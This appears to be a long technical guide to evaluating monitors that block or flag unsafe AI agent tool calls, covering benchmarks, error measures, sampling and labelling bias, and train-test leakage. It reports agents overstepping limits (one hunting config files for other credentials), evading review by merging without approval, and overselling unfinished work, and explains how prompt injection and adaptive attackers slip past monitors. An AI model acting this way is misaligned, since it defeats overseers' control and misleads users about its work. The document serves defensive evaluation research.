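# How to evaluate monitors of AI agent actions so that test scores predict deployment performance

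## What an action monitor does and what its test score should predict

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to run shell commands, send email, transfer money or edit files. An action monitor is a second program, often also a language model, that reads those calls and blocks or flags the ones it classifies as unsafe. Papers also call it a guard, guardrail or detector. A step is one call with its arguments and result, and a trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in a session.

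The older safeguard is a person who approves each action, but it quickly becomes less effective. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering report *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A monitor that replaces this person should come with evidence that it works well, usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of test cases. The number of past test attacks a monitor catches matters only because it may indicate how many future attacks it will catch, among actions no one has yet seen.

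### One tool call, from proposal to verdict

Suppose, as in a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the remote branches and writes a command to delete a batch of them. Before the command runs, the software checks it against two exemptions, one for tools listed as harmless, such as file reads, and one for edits inside the project folder. A remote deletion fits neither, so it goes to the monitor.

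The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain an attacker's text. On the first pass, the monitor answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the call, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. In this example, it should block the call because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and consults the user.

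Many monitors compute a score before they give a verdict. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) expresses the judgement of a step as a function of the proposed action, the earlier actions and their results, the user's request and, where available, the tool descriptions. If this function returns a score *s*, the monitor flags the step when *s* ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold. If a monitor only answers yes or no, the probability that its language model assigns to the answer can serve as the score. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) obtains such a score from AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. A lower threshold catches more unsafe actions but also flags more safe ones. A separate decision determines what follows a flag, such as a block, a question to the user or a place in an analyst's queue.

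### Kinds of monitor

Anthropic's monitor evaluates each step before it runs. Others audit the trajectory after the session ends. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes a detector that turns a completed session into a graph, with tool calls as nodes, and classifies the session as benign or attacked. Zavrak intends it for compliance audits and incident investigation. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents also works after the fact, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

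An auditor has the advantage of knowing how the session ended, but it discovers harms after they happen, so its score is not comparable to that of a blocking monitor, which prevents them. An auditor's score also counts sessions, while a blocking monitor's counts steps. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, independently of one another, and one flagged step is enough to flag the session, it will wrongly flag about 18% of safe twenty-step sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰).

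Monitors also differ in how they are built. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Zavrak's models learn from numerical representations of the text in each call and response, and Mou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn a language model into a step-level guard, TS-Guard. A prompted monitor is a general-purpose language model with written instructions and no further training for the task. Anthropic's monitor is prompted, as is AlignmentCheck, which judges whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set.

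The difference between trained and prompted monitors matters for testing because a trained classifier can learn the quirks of its training data. A prompted monitor has no such training set, but its developers can still fit it to a test by rewording the prompt until the score improves. Anthropic used a test set of real overreaching actions to tune how cautious its monitor's first pass should be, and used the same kind of data to compare options for what the monitor should read. This is a sensible way to build a product, but it makes scores on that set a weaker predictor of performance on new cases.

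### Where unsafe actions come from

An agent may take a harmful action because a malicious user asks for it, because a third party has planted instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads through a tool (indirect prompt injection), or because the agent goes wrong without any attack. Anthropic divides the last case into three. The agent may be overeager, as when one hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

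A monitor suited to one source can be useless against another. AlignmentCheck's question works when an injection pulls the agent away from the user's request. If the user is the villain, every harmful step serves the user's goal, and the correct answer to the question is that nothing is amiss. For this reason a benchmark's coverage matters as much as its size. Six benchmarks recur in the literature:

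- Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, give agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, and plant attackers' instructions in tool output to make 629 security test cases.
- *AgentHarm* (2024) consists of openly malicious user requests that take several tool calls to fulfil.
- TS-Bench, which Mou and colleagues built from the logs of four earlier datasets, has a label of safe, controversial or unsafe for each proposed step.
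- RAS-Eval, by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling…*, attacks agents as they use working tools; its current version has 200 normal and 800 attack tasks, but Zavrak used an earlier one with 80 tasks and 3,802 attack tasks.
- Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, offer 1,000 complete synthetic trajectories, 497 of them unsafe, with one verdict for each trajectory and none for single steps.
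- Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, generated 12,536 synthetic trajectories and labelled all 71,024 steps, including injections that the agent resisted and hard negatives, which are safe cases that resemble unsafe ones.

AgentDojo, AgentHarm and RAS-Eval mainly test agents, but they can be used to test monitors in two ways. *StepGuard* (2026) places the guard in front of the tools while the agent works, and counts both successful attacks and completed tasks. The other way is to record trajectories once and have the monitor score the recordings. This avoids rerunning the agent for each monitor and gives every monitor the same cases, but it cannot show what an agent does after a refusal, which is a major part of evaluating a monitor like Anthropic's.

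### The measures

Mou and colleagues ran TS-Guard on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo trajectories. Their published rates imply the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 315 | 37 | 352 |
| Safe steps | 64 | 804 | 868 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, here 315 of 352, or 89%. The remaining 11% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that the monitor flags, 64 of 868, or 7.4%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, 315 of 379, or 83%. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 29%. Precision would be lower if unsafe cases were rarer. Papers often also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right (92% here), and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.86).

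None of these numbers means much alone. On the same steps, GPT-4o, a prompted general-purpose model, had a recall of 100% but a precision of 39%, because it also flagged 540 of the 868 safe steps.

These measures all describe a monitor at one threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead describes how well the monitor's scores rank cases. It is the probability that a random unsafe case gets a higher score than a random safe one, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 a perfect ranking. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because the order stays the same, but it can push every safe case over the threshold. A monitor can therefore rank cases very well and still be unusable at the threshold its makers chose.

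### The prediction problem

Let *m*(*x*, *y*) be 1 when the monitor errs on a case *x* with true label *y*, and 0 otherwise. A test reports the average over *n* cases that someone has collected:

test error = (1/*n*) Σ *m*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Deployment performance is the expected value of the same quantity over future cases. For the miss rate, both averages include only unsafe cases, and for the false-positive rate, only safe ones. The test score can differ from deployment performance by chance. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% on 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. More cases of the same kind would narrow that interval, but they would not correct for any differences between testing and deployment in the cases, their labels, their proportions or the adversary.

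A monitor's miss rate depends partly on the test cases. The monitor that missed 17% of real overreaching actions missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the user's environment. Both figures are correct, but a reader who had only the second would greatly overestimate how well the monitor works on overeager agents.

Labeling choices can change a result just as much. Of the 731 steps that TS-Bench takes from *AgentHarm* runs, the annotators marked 210 unsafe and 315 controversial. The prevalence of unsafe steps is 29% if the controversial ones count as safe and 72% if they count as unsafe. Reasonable people disagree about which is right, and the choice determines whether blocking a controversial step is scored as a false alarm or a correct detection. A company whose policy defines "unsafe" differently will see different error rates from those in the paper.

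If the ratio of attacks to safe actions differs between the test and deployment, precision and accuracy will change, but recall and the false-positive rate will not, as long as the cases within each class stay the same. The mix within each class matters too. If hard negatives, which are safe actions that look like attacks, make up a larger share of safe actions in deployment than in the test, false alarms will rise. Test attacks are fixed, but an adaptive attacker chooses attacks with the monitor in mind, so the distribution of future cases depends partly on the monitor.

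A test that uses unusually malicious attacks may still understate how often a monitor will miss harmful actions in deployment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, after improvements, the monitor missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted into coding trajectories, and warns against taking this as the miss rate on real traffic. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, but the March results suggest that this doesn't make 7% an upper bound, because the synthetic attacks in those results were the easier cases to catch. The 7% also combines attacks that Apollo had shared with the developers, who strengthened the monitor against them, with attacks it had held back. Reasoning alone can't establish whether 7% is too high or too low an estimate for real traffic.

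### Ten known pitfalls

Security researchers met most of these difficulties long before there were agents to monitor, in the detection of malware and network intrusions. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list ten pitfalls:

1. Sampling bias: the data do not represent the real distribution of cases.
2. Label inaccuracy: the labels are wrong or unstable.
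3. Data snooping: the model learns from information that it would not have in practice.
4. Spurious correlations: the model separates the classes by artefacts that have nothing to do with the security problem.
5. Biased parameter selection: settings such as the threshold depend indirectly on the test set.
6. Inappropriate baseline: the study compares the system with few other methods, or none.
7. Inappropriate performance measures: the measures ignore the conditions of use, such as the need for few false alarms.
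8. Base-rate fallacy: the interpretation overlooks how heavily safe cases outnumber unsafe ones.
9. Lab-only evaluation: the study never leaves the laboratory and does not discuss what that implies.
10. Inappropriate threat model: the study ignores attacks on the learning system itself.

Nearly all of them can make a test score a bad predictor of deployment performance. The exception is an inappropriate baseline, where the score may be sound but nobody can tell whether a simpler method would have matched it.

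Arp and colleagues then looked for the ten pitfalls in 30 papers published over the previous decade at the four leading security conferences, with two reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The 30 papers were chosen as examples from a range of topics, not sampled at random, so the percentages don't generalize to the whole field. The reviewers contacted 135 authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, which makes the verdicts hard to dismiss as uncharitable.

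Language models have added to the list of pitfalls. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls, including test data leaking into training, unchecked labels generated by a language model, and sensitivity to prompt wording. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. The most common, fully present in 73.6% of the papers, was failing to identify the exact model.

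A test score for a prompted monitor applies only to the model version that was tested, so strictly speaking it stops being valid when the provider updates the model. The difference between versions can be large. When Evertz and colleagues reran a published method for detecting hate speech, its recall was 82% with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another. Detecting hate speech is a different task from monitoring actions, but the method was built the same way as a prompted monitor, from a general model with fixed instructions.

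### How researchers have tested agent monitors so far

Abbasi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the old problems persist. They audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent trajectories. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied the share. The 86% is from Zavrak's study and simply reflects the sessions RAS-Eval supplied, of which 3,797 were attacked and 605 were benign. A program that flagged every session in that set without reading it would score 100% recall and 86% precision.

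Six of the eleven studies reported no test on a second benchmark or data source. The other five reported only a partial one, for instance using anomalies from another source without matching benign sessions. Eight studies tested some limited form of distribution shift, such as unseen tasks. Only four gave a measure or curve that does not depend on a single threshold. One study, of a system called Praetor, included adaptive attackers.

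Abbasi and colleagues state that their audit was not a systematic review. They ran targeted searches up to September 2026 without a registered protocol and may have missed relevant detectors. One of the eleven evaluations is an odd target for criticism because it covers a simple baseline that Pinjari and Saint-Germain never proposed as a monitor. They ran it to check that surface features could not solve AgentDrift. But five of the other ten evaluations still report no result from a second benchmark or source, and none shows what happens when attacks become rarer.

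## Where the test cases and their labels come from

The attack shares of 16% to 86% that Abbasi and colleagues found in published test sets are by-products of how researchers assembled the cases. Building a test set involves producing unsafe cases, producing safe cases (often the work of different people), and deciding which cases to discard. Any of these steps can make a test set unlike deployment traffic, a problem Arp and colleagues call sampling bias.

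The effect on a score is easy to write down. Let *mₖ* be a monitor's miss rate for unsafe actions of kind *k*, *wₖ* the share of that kind among the unsafe test cases, and *vₖ* its share among the unsafe actions in deployment. If cases of one kind are equally hard in both places, then

test miss rate − deployment miss rate = Σ (*wₖ* − *vₖ*) *mₖ*

The difference is zero if the two mixes match, or if the monitor misses every kind equally often. The same formula applies to false alarms, with kinds of safe action in place of kinds of unsafe action. Kinds can be defined by the type of harm, the model that ran the agent, or the program that wrote the text.

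### Who produced the cases

For their AgentDojo tests, Abbasi and colleagues used published recorded runs of five models. They labeled a run benign if it contained no attack, and compromised if it contained an attack that succeeded. One version of GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the compromised runs, so recall on these data mainly measures how well a monitor recognizes a hijacked GPT-4o.

They also dropped runs with fewer than two tool calls. Their counts imply the following losses.

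| Type of run | Before the filter | Dropped | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 628 | 236 | 38% |
| Compromised | 2,364 | 70 | 3% |
| Attacked without success | 7,247 | 2,260 | 31% |

Filtering by length alone removed more than a third of the benign runs, including 77 of the 132 by Gemini 2.0 Flash, but hardly any of the hijacked ones. A false-positive rate measured on the remaining runs doesn't show how often a monitor would flag very short safe sessions, which may be common in a security team's own traffic.

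The imbalance between models had little effect on one important result. When Abbasi and colleagues reweighted the compromised runs to match the benign runs' mix of models, AlignmentCheck's AUROC rose only from 0.930 to 0.940. They could check this because the recordings include the name of the model behind each run, and more than one model had supplied both compromised and benign runs.

RAS-Eval doesn't allow such a check. In the version that Zavrak used, eight models produced the benign sessions, but a single model, GLM-4-Flash, produced all the attacked ones. Every session from any other model is therefore benign, so a classifier could improve its score by recognizing which sessions came from GLM-4-Flash. Reweighting can't fix this, because there are no attacked sessions from other models to weight more heavily. Zavrak also built a larger, combined dataset, but it has a similar flaw, because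 832 of its benign sessions come from a source that supplied no attacks.

Synthetic test cases may also favor a monitor that runs on a model related to the one that wrote them. A Llama 3.3 model generated AgentDrift, where AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.856 when it ran on Llama 3.3 and 0.817 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDojo, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 0.930 and 0.934. The shared model family could explain this pattern, but so could the models' different capabilities or the coarser score used in the Claude version.

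*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from the harmless-looking early steps of a trajectory whether an unethical act will follow. GPT-5-mini wrote the benchmark's 1,000 short trajectories and then got the highest average score of any model tested, so the paper leaves it out of the ranking as a sensible precaution.

### The kind of harm sampled

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on two sets of cases. On a curated set of 60 tool calls, covering risks such as leaks of personal data, overspending and destructive commands, it caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the safe calls. On cases from AgentDojo, it caught only 54% of the injections and wrongly blocked 10% of the safe cases. A test with equal numbers of violations from the two sets would give a recall of about 70%, and changing the proportions could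 move that figure anywhere between 54% and 85%.

Ray's explanation is that a classifier built to detect harmful content transfers only partly to detecting violations of an agent's policy. This is plausible, since a request to forward an email contains nothing offensive. But the two sets also differ in format. The curated cases are complete tool calls, while the AgentDojo cases are only instructions, 97 from users and 35 from attackers, without the history that would show who gave them. The sample is also small, so the recall of 54% on 35 attacks has a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 70%.

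Scores also dropped for general-purpose models. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-32B only on the curated calls would have seen a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.998, but with the same fixed prompt, its AUROC on the AgentDojo instructions was about 0.81.

Scores also depend on how much of the trajectory a test includes. Qwen3Guard-8B, another safety classifier, averaged an F1 of 0.22 on the early steps in PreAct-Bench, but scored between 0.70 and 1.00, depending on the domain, once the openly unethical step was visible. A test on complete trajectories is far too easy for a monitor meant to stop actions before they happen.

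### When benchmarks disagree

One benchmark can stand in for the others only if they all rank systems in a similar order. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models acting as agents on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent (another benchmark of indirect prompt injection) and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints to meet performance targets.

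Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement. Four unrelated rankings have a W of 0.25 on average. They found 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so the agreement was no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied with two others as the least safe on AgentDojo.

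This comparison supports only a limited conclusion, partly because just 11 models completed all four benchmarks. With so few models, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28 between benchmarks, so the test could easily miss a weak positive relation. The InjecAgent ranking also contains almost no information, because ten of the 11 models tied at zero and the eleventh failed only one case out of 50. Disagreement between benchmarks is not always a fault, since refusing a malicious user and resisting a planted instruction are different abilities, and a model may well have one without the other.

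Three models succumbed to every attack in one injection benchmark, AgentDojo, and to none in the other, InjecAgent. Li and colleagues take the 100% rates as genuine because the order of the models was consistent across AgentDojo's workspaces, but a set-up fault shared by all the workspaces would look consistent too. Whether or not the rates are genuine, a finding that a model "resists prompt injection" describes its behaviour on one collection of injections. The study ranks agents, not monitors, so it can't show that rankings of monitors are equally unstable, but it does give a reason to test monitors on several collections before assuming that their rankings are stable.

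### Cases from real traffic

Real cases with reliable labels are scarce. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 34 run in sandboxes and only one runs in a live environment. The evaluation organization METR released its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), with 10,919 labelled transcripts, because no such data was publicly available for realistic agent tasks. Even in this dataset, some of the misbehaviour was prompted.

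Transluce, an AI research organization, looked for misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use (Zhang 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. The study covered monitor evasion and overselling. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens review or oversight without the user's permission, for instance by merging code into the main branch without approval. In overselling, the agent gives the user a false impression of how complete or well tested its work is.

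A language model, Claude Opus 5, labelled every session using a written rubric. A case was severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. Zhang's team had refined the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions by reading cases that the model labelled severe and comparing its labels with a small hand-labelled set. For each case labelled severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then generated an argument against the label, and the team reviewed the disagreements.

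| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

The rates in the two columns differ more than tenfold, even though both come from real coding sessions judged in the same way, so a benchmark has no single real-world rate to copy. Neither set represents coding agents in general. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), its sessions come from developers who chose to log their work publicly, and these early adopters may not resemble other users. A bigger sample wouldn't necessarily help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with chat histories found through GitHub's code search to reach 20,574 sessions, but these too are only sessions that developers made public. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because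 each model worked on a different, non-random subset.

The study is more useful for estimating how often these behaviours occur than as a ready-made test for action monitors. Overselling happens in what the agent tells the user, so a monitor that reads only tool calls can't detect it. The team designed its checks mainly to remove false positives among the severe cases, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

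If one language model finds the cases used to test another, the cases it misses are a serious problem. Suppose traffic contains 100 unsafe actions and the first model finds 60. The monitor under test flags 57 of those 60, but only 13 of the 40 the first model missed. Its measured recall is 95%, but its true recall is 70%. Searching for sessions in which a developer objected has a similar defect, since it finds only the harms the developer noticed.

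### The same command, safe or unsafe

An action's label depends on its context. Deleting a remote branch is fine if the user asked for it but harmful if the agent did it on a guess. In 65 of the 392 benign AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used, the user directly requested something that is an attacker's goal elsewhere in the benchmark, so the action was legitimate.

Ray isolated this effect with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair contained the same instruction and the same call with the same arguments, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from the output of a tool, which had no authority to give orders, in the other. A judge that sees only the call can't do better than guess which case is unauthorized. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorized case as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model gave both cases the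 same score in 108 pairs, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did so in all 123.

Annotators need that context as much as monitors do. If annotators see the user's request and the monitor doesn't, the test contains cases that the monitor lacks the information to get right. If a fraction *q* of the test consists of pairs with identical calls but opposite labels, no monitor that reads only the call can exceed an accuracy of 1 − *q*/2. It may be fair to count these errors against the monitor's design, but the report should separate them from errors of judgement.

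### Annotators who disagree

Even people with the full context often disagree. For PreAct-Bench, at least two people rated each of 200 trajectories from 0 (ethical) to 5 (most unethical). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was about the same when the ratings were reduced to ethical or unethical (0.464), and with those two labels it was only 0.359 on cybersecurity cases.

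The annotators disagreed partly because they had to predict an action that hadn't happened yet. People who judge completed actions should agree more often. But the benchmark's makers removed annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, which probably made the remaining ones look more consistent than a fresh group would be.

Agreement among language models is a poor substitute. Ray found that a panel of models from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with AgentDojo's labels, which depend on who gave an instruction. The models may all have based their answers on whether the instruction sounded dangerous.

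Wrong labels distort scores even if they favour no monitor. If a fraction *a* of the cases labelled unsafe are really safe, and the errors have nothing to do with the monitor's own, then

measured recall = (1 − *a*) × true recall + *a* × false-positive rate

If one label in ten is wrong, a monitor with a true recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% appears to have a recall of 86%. If the labels come from a model that makes the same mistakes as the monitor, the monitor instead looks better than it is.

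### Attempted and successful attacks

The AgentDojo recordings contain 4,987 unsuccessful attacks, more than twice the number of successful ones. Whether these count as safe, unsafe or neither can change the result. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift distinguished compromised AgentDojo runs from benign ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47. When they added the unsuccessful attacks to the safe class, the same detector's AUROC rose to 0.63. It rose only because the detector happened to give unsuccessful attacks lower scores than benign runs, which made them easier to tell apart from compromised runs.

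The right label for an unsuccessful attack depends on what the monitor is for. If the agent read a planted instruction and ignored it, a blocking monitor should let the agent continue, while an analyst might still want to know about the attempt. But "unsuccessful" can also cover an agent that tried to obey the attacker and failed for a technical reason, and a monitor should catch that. Labels based on outcomes can also count a run as compromised when the agent was not hijacked. For denial-of-service attacks, AgentDojo counts a run as compromised whenever the agent fails to finish the user's task, even if the agent was just incompetent. This rule determined the label for 101 of the compromised runs.

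A label for a whole session is even less suitable for its individual steps. Ray logged every call in a set of live AgentDojo runs but chose not to compute step-level scores from them, because a session in which an attack succeeded also contains many harmless calls. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a session can also reach the correct result after a dangerous step, and a benchmark that checks only the result will miss that step.

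### A sampling and labelling design

The design should start from a written description of the target population, such as all the calls proposed by a company's coding agents that will reach the monitor over the next three months. The population should include only calls that reach the monitor because software like Anthropic's exempts many harmless calls beforehand, and including those in the test would make the false-positive rate look too low. Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to choose the purpose of an analysis before reading any logs, since the purpose determines which errors they most need to avoid.

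A random sample of recent sessions from that population can supply most of the safe cases but few unsafe ones. At the SWE-chat rate of 1.9%, finding 100 severe cases of monitor evasion takes about 5,300 sessions, and at a rate of 0.1% it would take 100,000. Most tests therefore need staged attacks and staged mistakes. Testers should run these on the same tasks as the safe sessions, with the same agent models and tools, and also run each task without the attack. They can then check the result by tabulating sources against labels. If a model or dataset appears under only one label, as in RAS-Eval, the test can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the attack.

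Hard negatives should come from the same process. Ray's method of keeping the call and changing who authorized it is an easy way to make them. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that hard negatives use the same templates as attacked trajectories, and that every study report false-positive rates separately for each type of safe case, because the mix of types strongly affects precision. Evaluators should apply any filter to all classes and report how many cases it removes from each.

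Two annotators should then label each case independently, without seeing the monitor's verdict. They need the user's request, the earlier steps and the written policy. They can record four facts instead of a single verdict: whether an attack was present, whether the agent attempted a harmful action, whether the action took effect, and whether the user had authorized it. Testers can then score different monitors against different combinations of these facts without relabeling the data. They should report the agreement between annotators before removing any annotator or settling any dispute.

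Disputed cases should stay in the test set under a separate label. The rubric in the longer version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses a "tough call" label for cases that would go either way if judged repeatedly. One example is an agent that listed a new menu link as verified although it had no access to the page. Dropping such cases makes the monitor look better than it is. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 clearly unsafe actions and 20 of 40 disputed ones. Its recall is 90% without the disputed cases and 79% if they all count as unsafe. If they all count as safe, the monitor has 20 more false alarms. The testers should publish the results both ways.

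## Random splits and duplicated cases

Developers who train a monitor usually set aside a random sample of the labeled cases for testing. A random split is sound if the cases are unrelated, but agent benchmarks tend to produce families of related cases. Zavrak got 4,402 sessions from RAS-Eval's 80 tasks, because several models attempted the tasks and many attacks disrupted them. A random split spreads each family across the training and test sets, so the monitor is tested on cases that closely resemble those it was trained on. This is a form of data snooping, one of the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues list. A group split avoids the problem by keeping related cases, such as all runs of one task, in the same set.

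If *f* is the share of test cases with a near-twin in training, then

test accuracy = *f* × accuracy on twins + (1 − *f*) × accuracy on the rest

Suppose 40% of test cases have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a monitor is right on 99% of those but only 75% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.846, almost ten points higher than it would be on new tasks. A second monitor that is right on 85% of the near-duplicates and 82% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 0.832. A developer who compared overall accuracy would pick the first monitor, even though the second would do better on new tasks.

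The right value of *f* is its value in deployment, which may be above zero. A company whose agent compiles the same report every night will see many actions that resemble training cases. If 10% of its traffic had near-duplicates in training, the first monitor's accuracy would be about 77%. Reporting accuracy separately for cases with and without near-duplicates lets readers calculate the overall accuracy for their own traffic.

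Under a random split, a test case from a large family will almost certainly have a related case in the training set. If 70% of cases go to training, the chance that a test case has no related case there is 30% for a family of two and below 1% for a family of five. RAS-Eval has an average of 55 sessions per task.

### The same detector under two splits

Zavrak measured the effect by training a graph attention network, which passes information along the links between tool calls, on each kind of split. Both splits used 70% of the data for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, and 20% for testing. The random split kept the proportion of attacked sessions equal in all three parts. The task-disjoint split kept all sessions from a task in the same part, so the test set contained about 16 tasks that appeared in neither of the other parts.

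The network received either metadata or content features. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments, which is a number that is always the same for the same arguments. The content features represented the text of the arguments and responses.

| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
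| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

Zavrak suggests that because different RAS-Eval tasks use different tools, the metadata network could learn a signature for each task. Recognizing the task helps predict attacks if some tasks have a larger share of attacked sessions than others. For example, half the sessions might come from tasks where 90% of sessions are attacked, and half from tasks where 10% are. A program that scores each session only by its task's attack share would then get an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish attacked sessions from others within a task. On new tasks it would do no better than chance. A network can also learn signs of attack that are specific to one task, such as a response length that is unusual for that task but may be normal in another.

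The content features lost fewer points, but their scores may have misled developers more. An AUROC of 0.992 means the network wrongly ranks one in 125 pairs of sessions, but on new tasks it wrongly ranked one in nine.

Each score is an average over three runs with different random seeds. That is enough to show that the random split inflated the content score, but it leaves the size of the larger drop in the metadata score very uncertain. On the task-disjoint split, the content score had a standard deviation of 0.023, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.95, well below the random-split score of 0.992. The metadata score was 0.640 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and its interval of about 0.38 to 0.90 is wide enough to include the random-split score. One of Zavrak's tables attributes the 0.640 to the graph attention network and another attributes it to GraphSAGE, so it's unclear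 which network this standard deviation describes.

Memory may not be the whole explanation, because holding out a task can also hold out tools that only that task uses. The network would then lose points because it hasn't seen those tools, which is a separate problem from remembering old tasks.

A task-disjoint test can still yield high scores. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975 on new tasks with the same kind of text representation. But GraphSAGE's 0.971 on Zavrak's combined dataset is suspect. Zavrak split that dataset at random, reasoning that it has no shared task structure, yet 71% of its sessions come from RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks. On RAS-Eval alone, with the tasks kept apart, GraphSAGE scored 0.917. Zavrak suspects that cues about each session's source raised the combined score, and memorized tasks probably raised it too.

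### When holding out tasks costs little

Abbasi and colleagues found almost no such inflation on AgentDrift. Each of its synthetic trajectories takes place in a "world" with an invented user, company, contacts and date. Under the benchmark's standard split, 99.3% of test trajectories shared their world with a training trajectory, so detectors could have memorized details of those worlds. The researchers re-split the data five times so that no world appeared in both the training and test sets. Across 25 comparisons of detectors and splits, they found no drop in AUROC distinguishable from chance.

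Holding out 35 tasks also made little difference. AUROC rose by 0.023 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.049) for a logistic regression that combined tool counts with behavioral features, and fell by 0.020 (−0.054 to 0.008) for a recurrent network, which processes the calls in order. The network's true drop could be about 0.05, which is still only a fifth of the gap that Zavrak found for metadata.

Memorizing a task raises a monitor's score only if the monitor can recognize the task from its inputs and the task predicts the label. All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so tool names do little to identify the task. A logistic regression given only tool counts scored 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. In RAS-Eval, the tools differ from task to task, and a similar feature did identify the task.

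A small drop in score doesn't prove that a split is clean, because the monitor may rely on something else that the training and test sets share. AgentDrift's generator used a different template for each category of trajectory, and the same templates appear in both sets whether one holds out worlds or tasks.

Near-duplicates split between training and test sets can even lower a score. To train its monitor, *StepGuard* generates an unsafe trajectory and then two safe ones that begin with exactly the same steps and diverge only at the risky step. If the unsafe trajectory went into the training set and a safe one into the test set, a monitor that had memorized the opening would wrongly flag the safe one. *StepGuard* doesn't have this problem because it tests on other benchmarks, but anyone who splits such data should put all three trajectories in the same set.

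### Choosing what to hold out

A case can belong to several families at once. AgentDojo pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals, so two attacked runs may share a task, a goal, both or neither. When Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested detectors within AgentDojo, they usually kept runs of the same user task on the same side of the split. With that grouping, three detectors that could not read the text of calls or results had AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.840. When the researchers instead grouped the compromised runs by the attacker's goal, the AUROCs of such detectors fell to 0.645 to 0.719.

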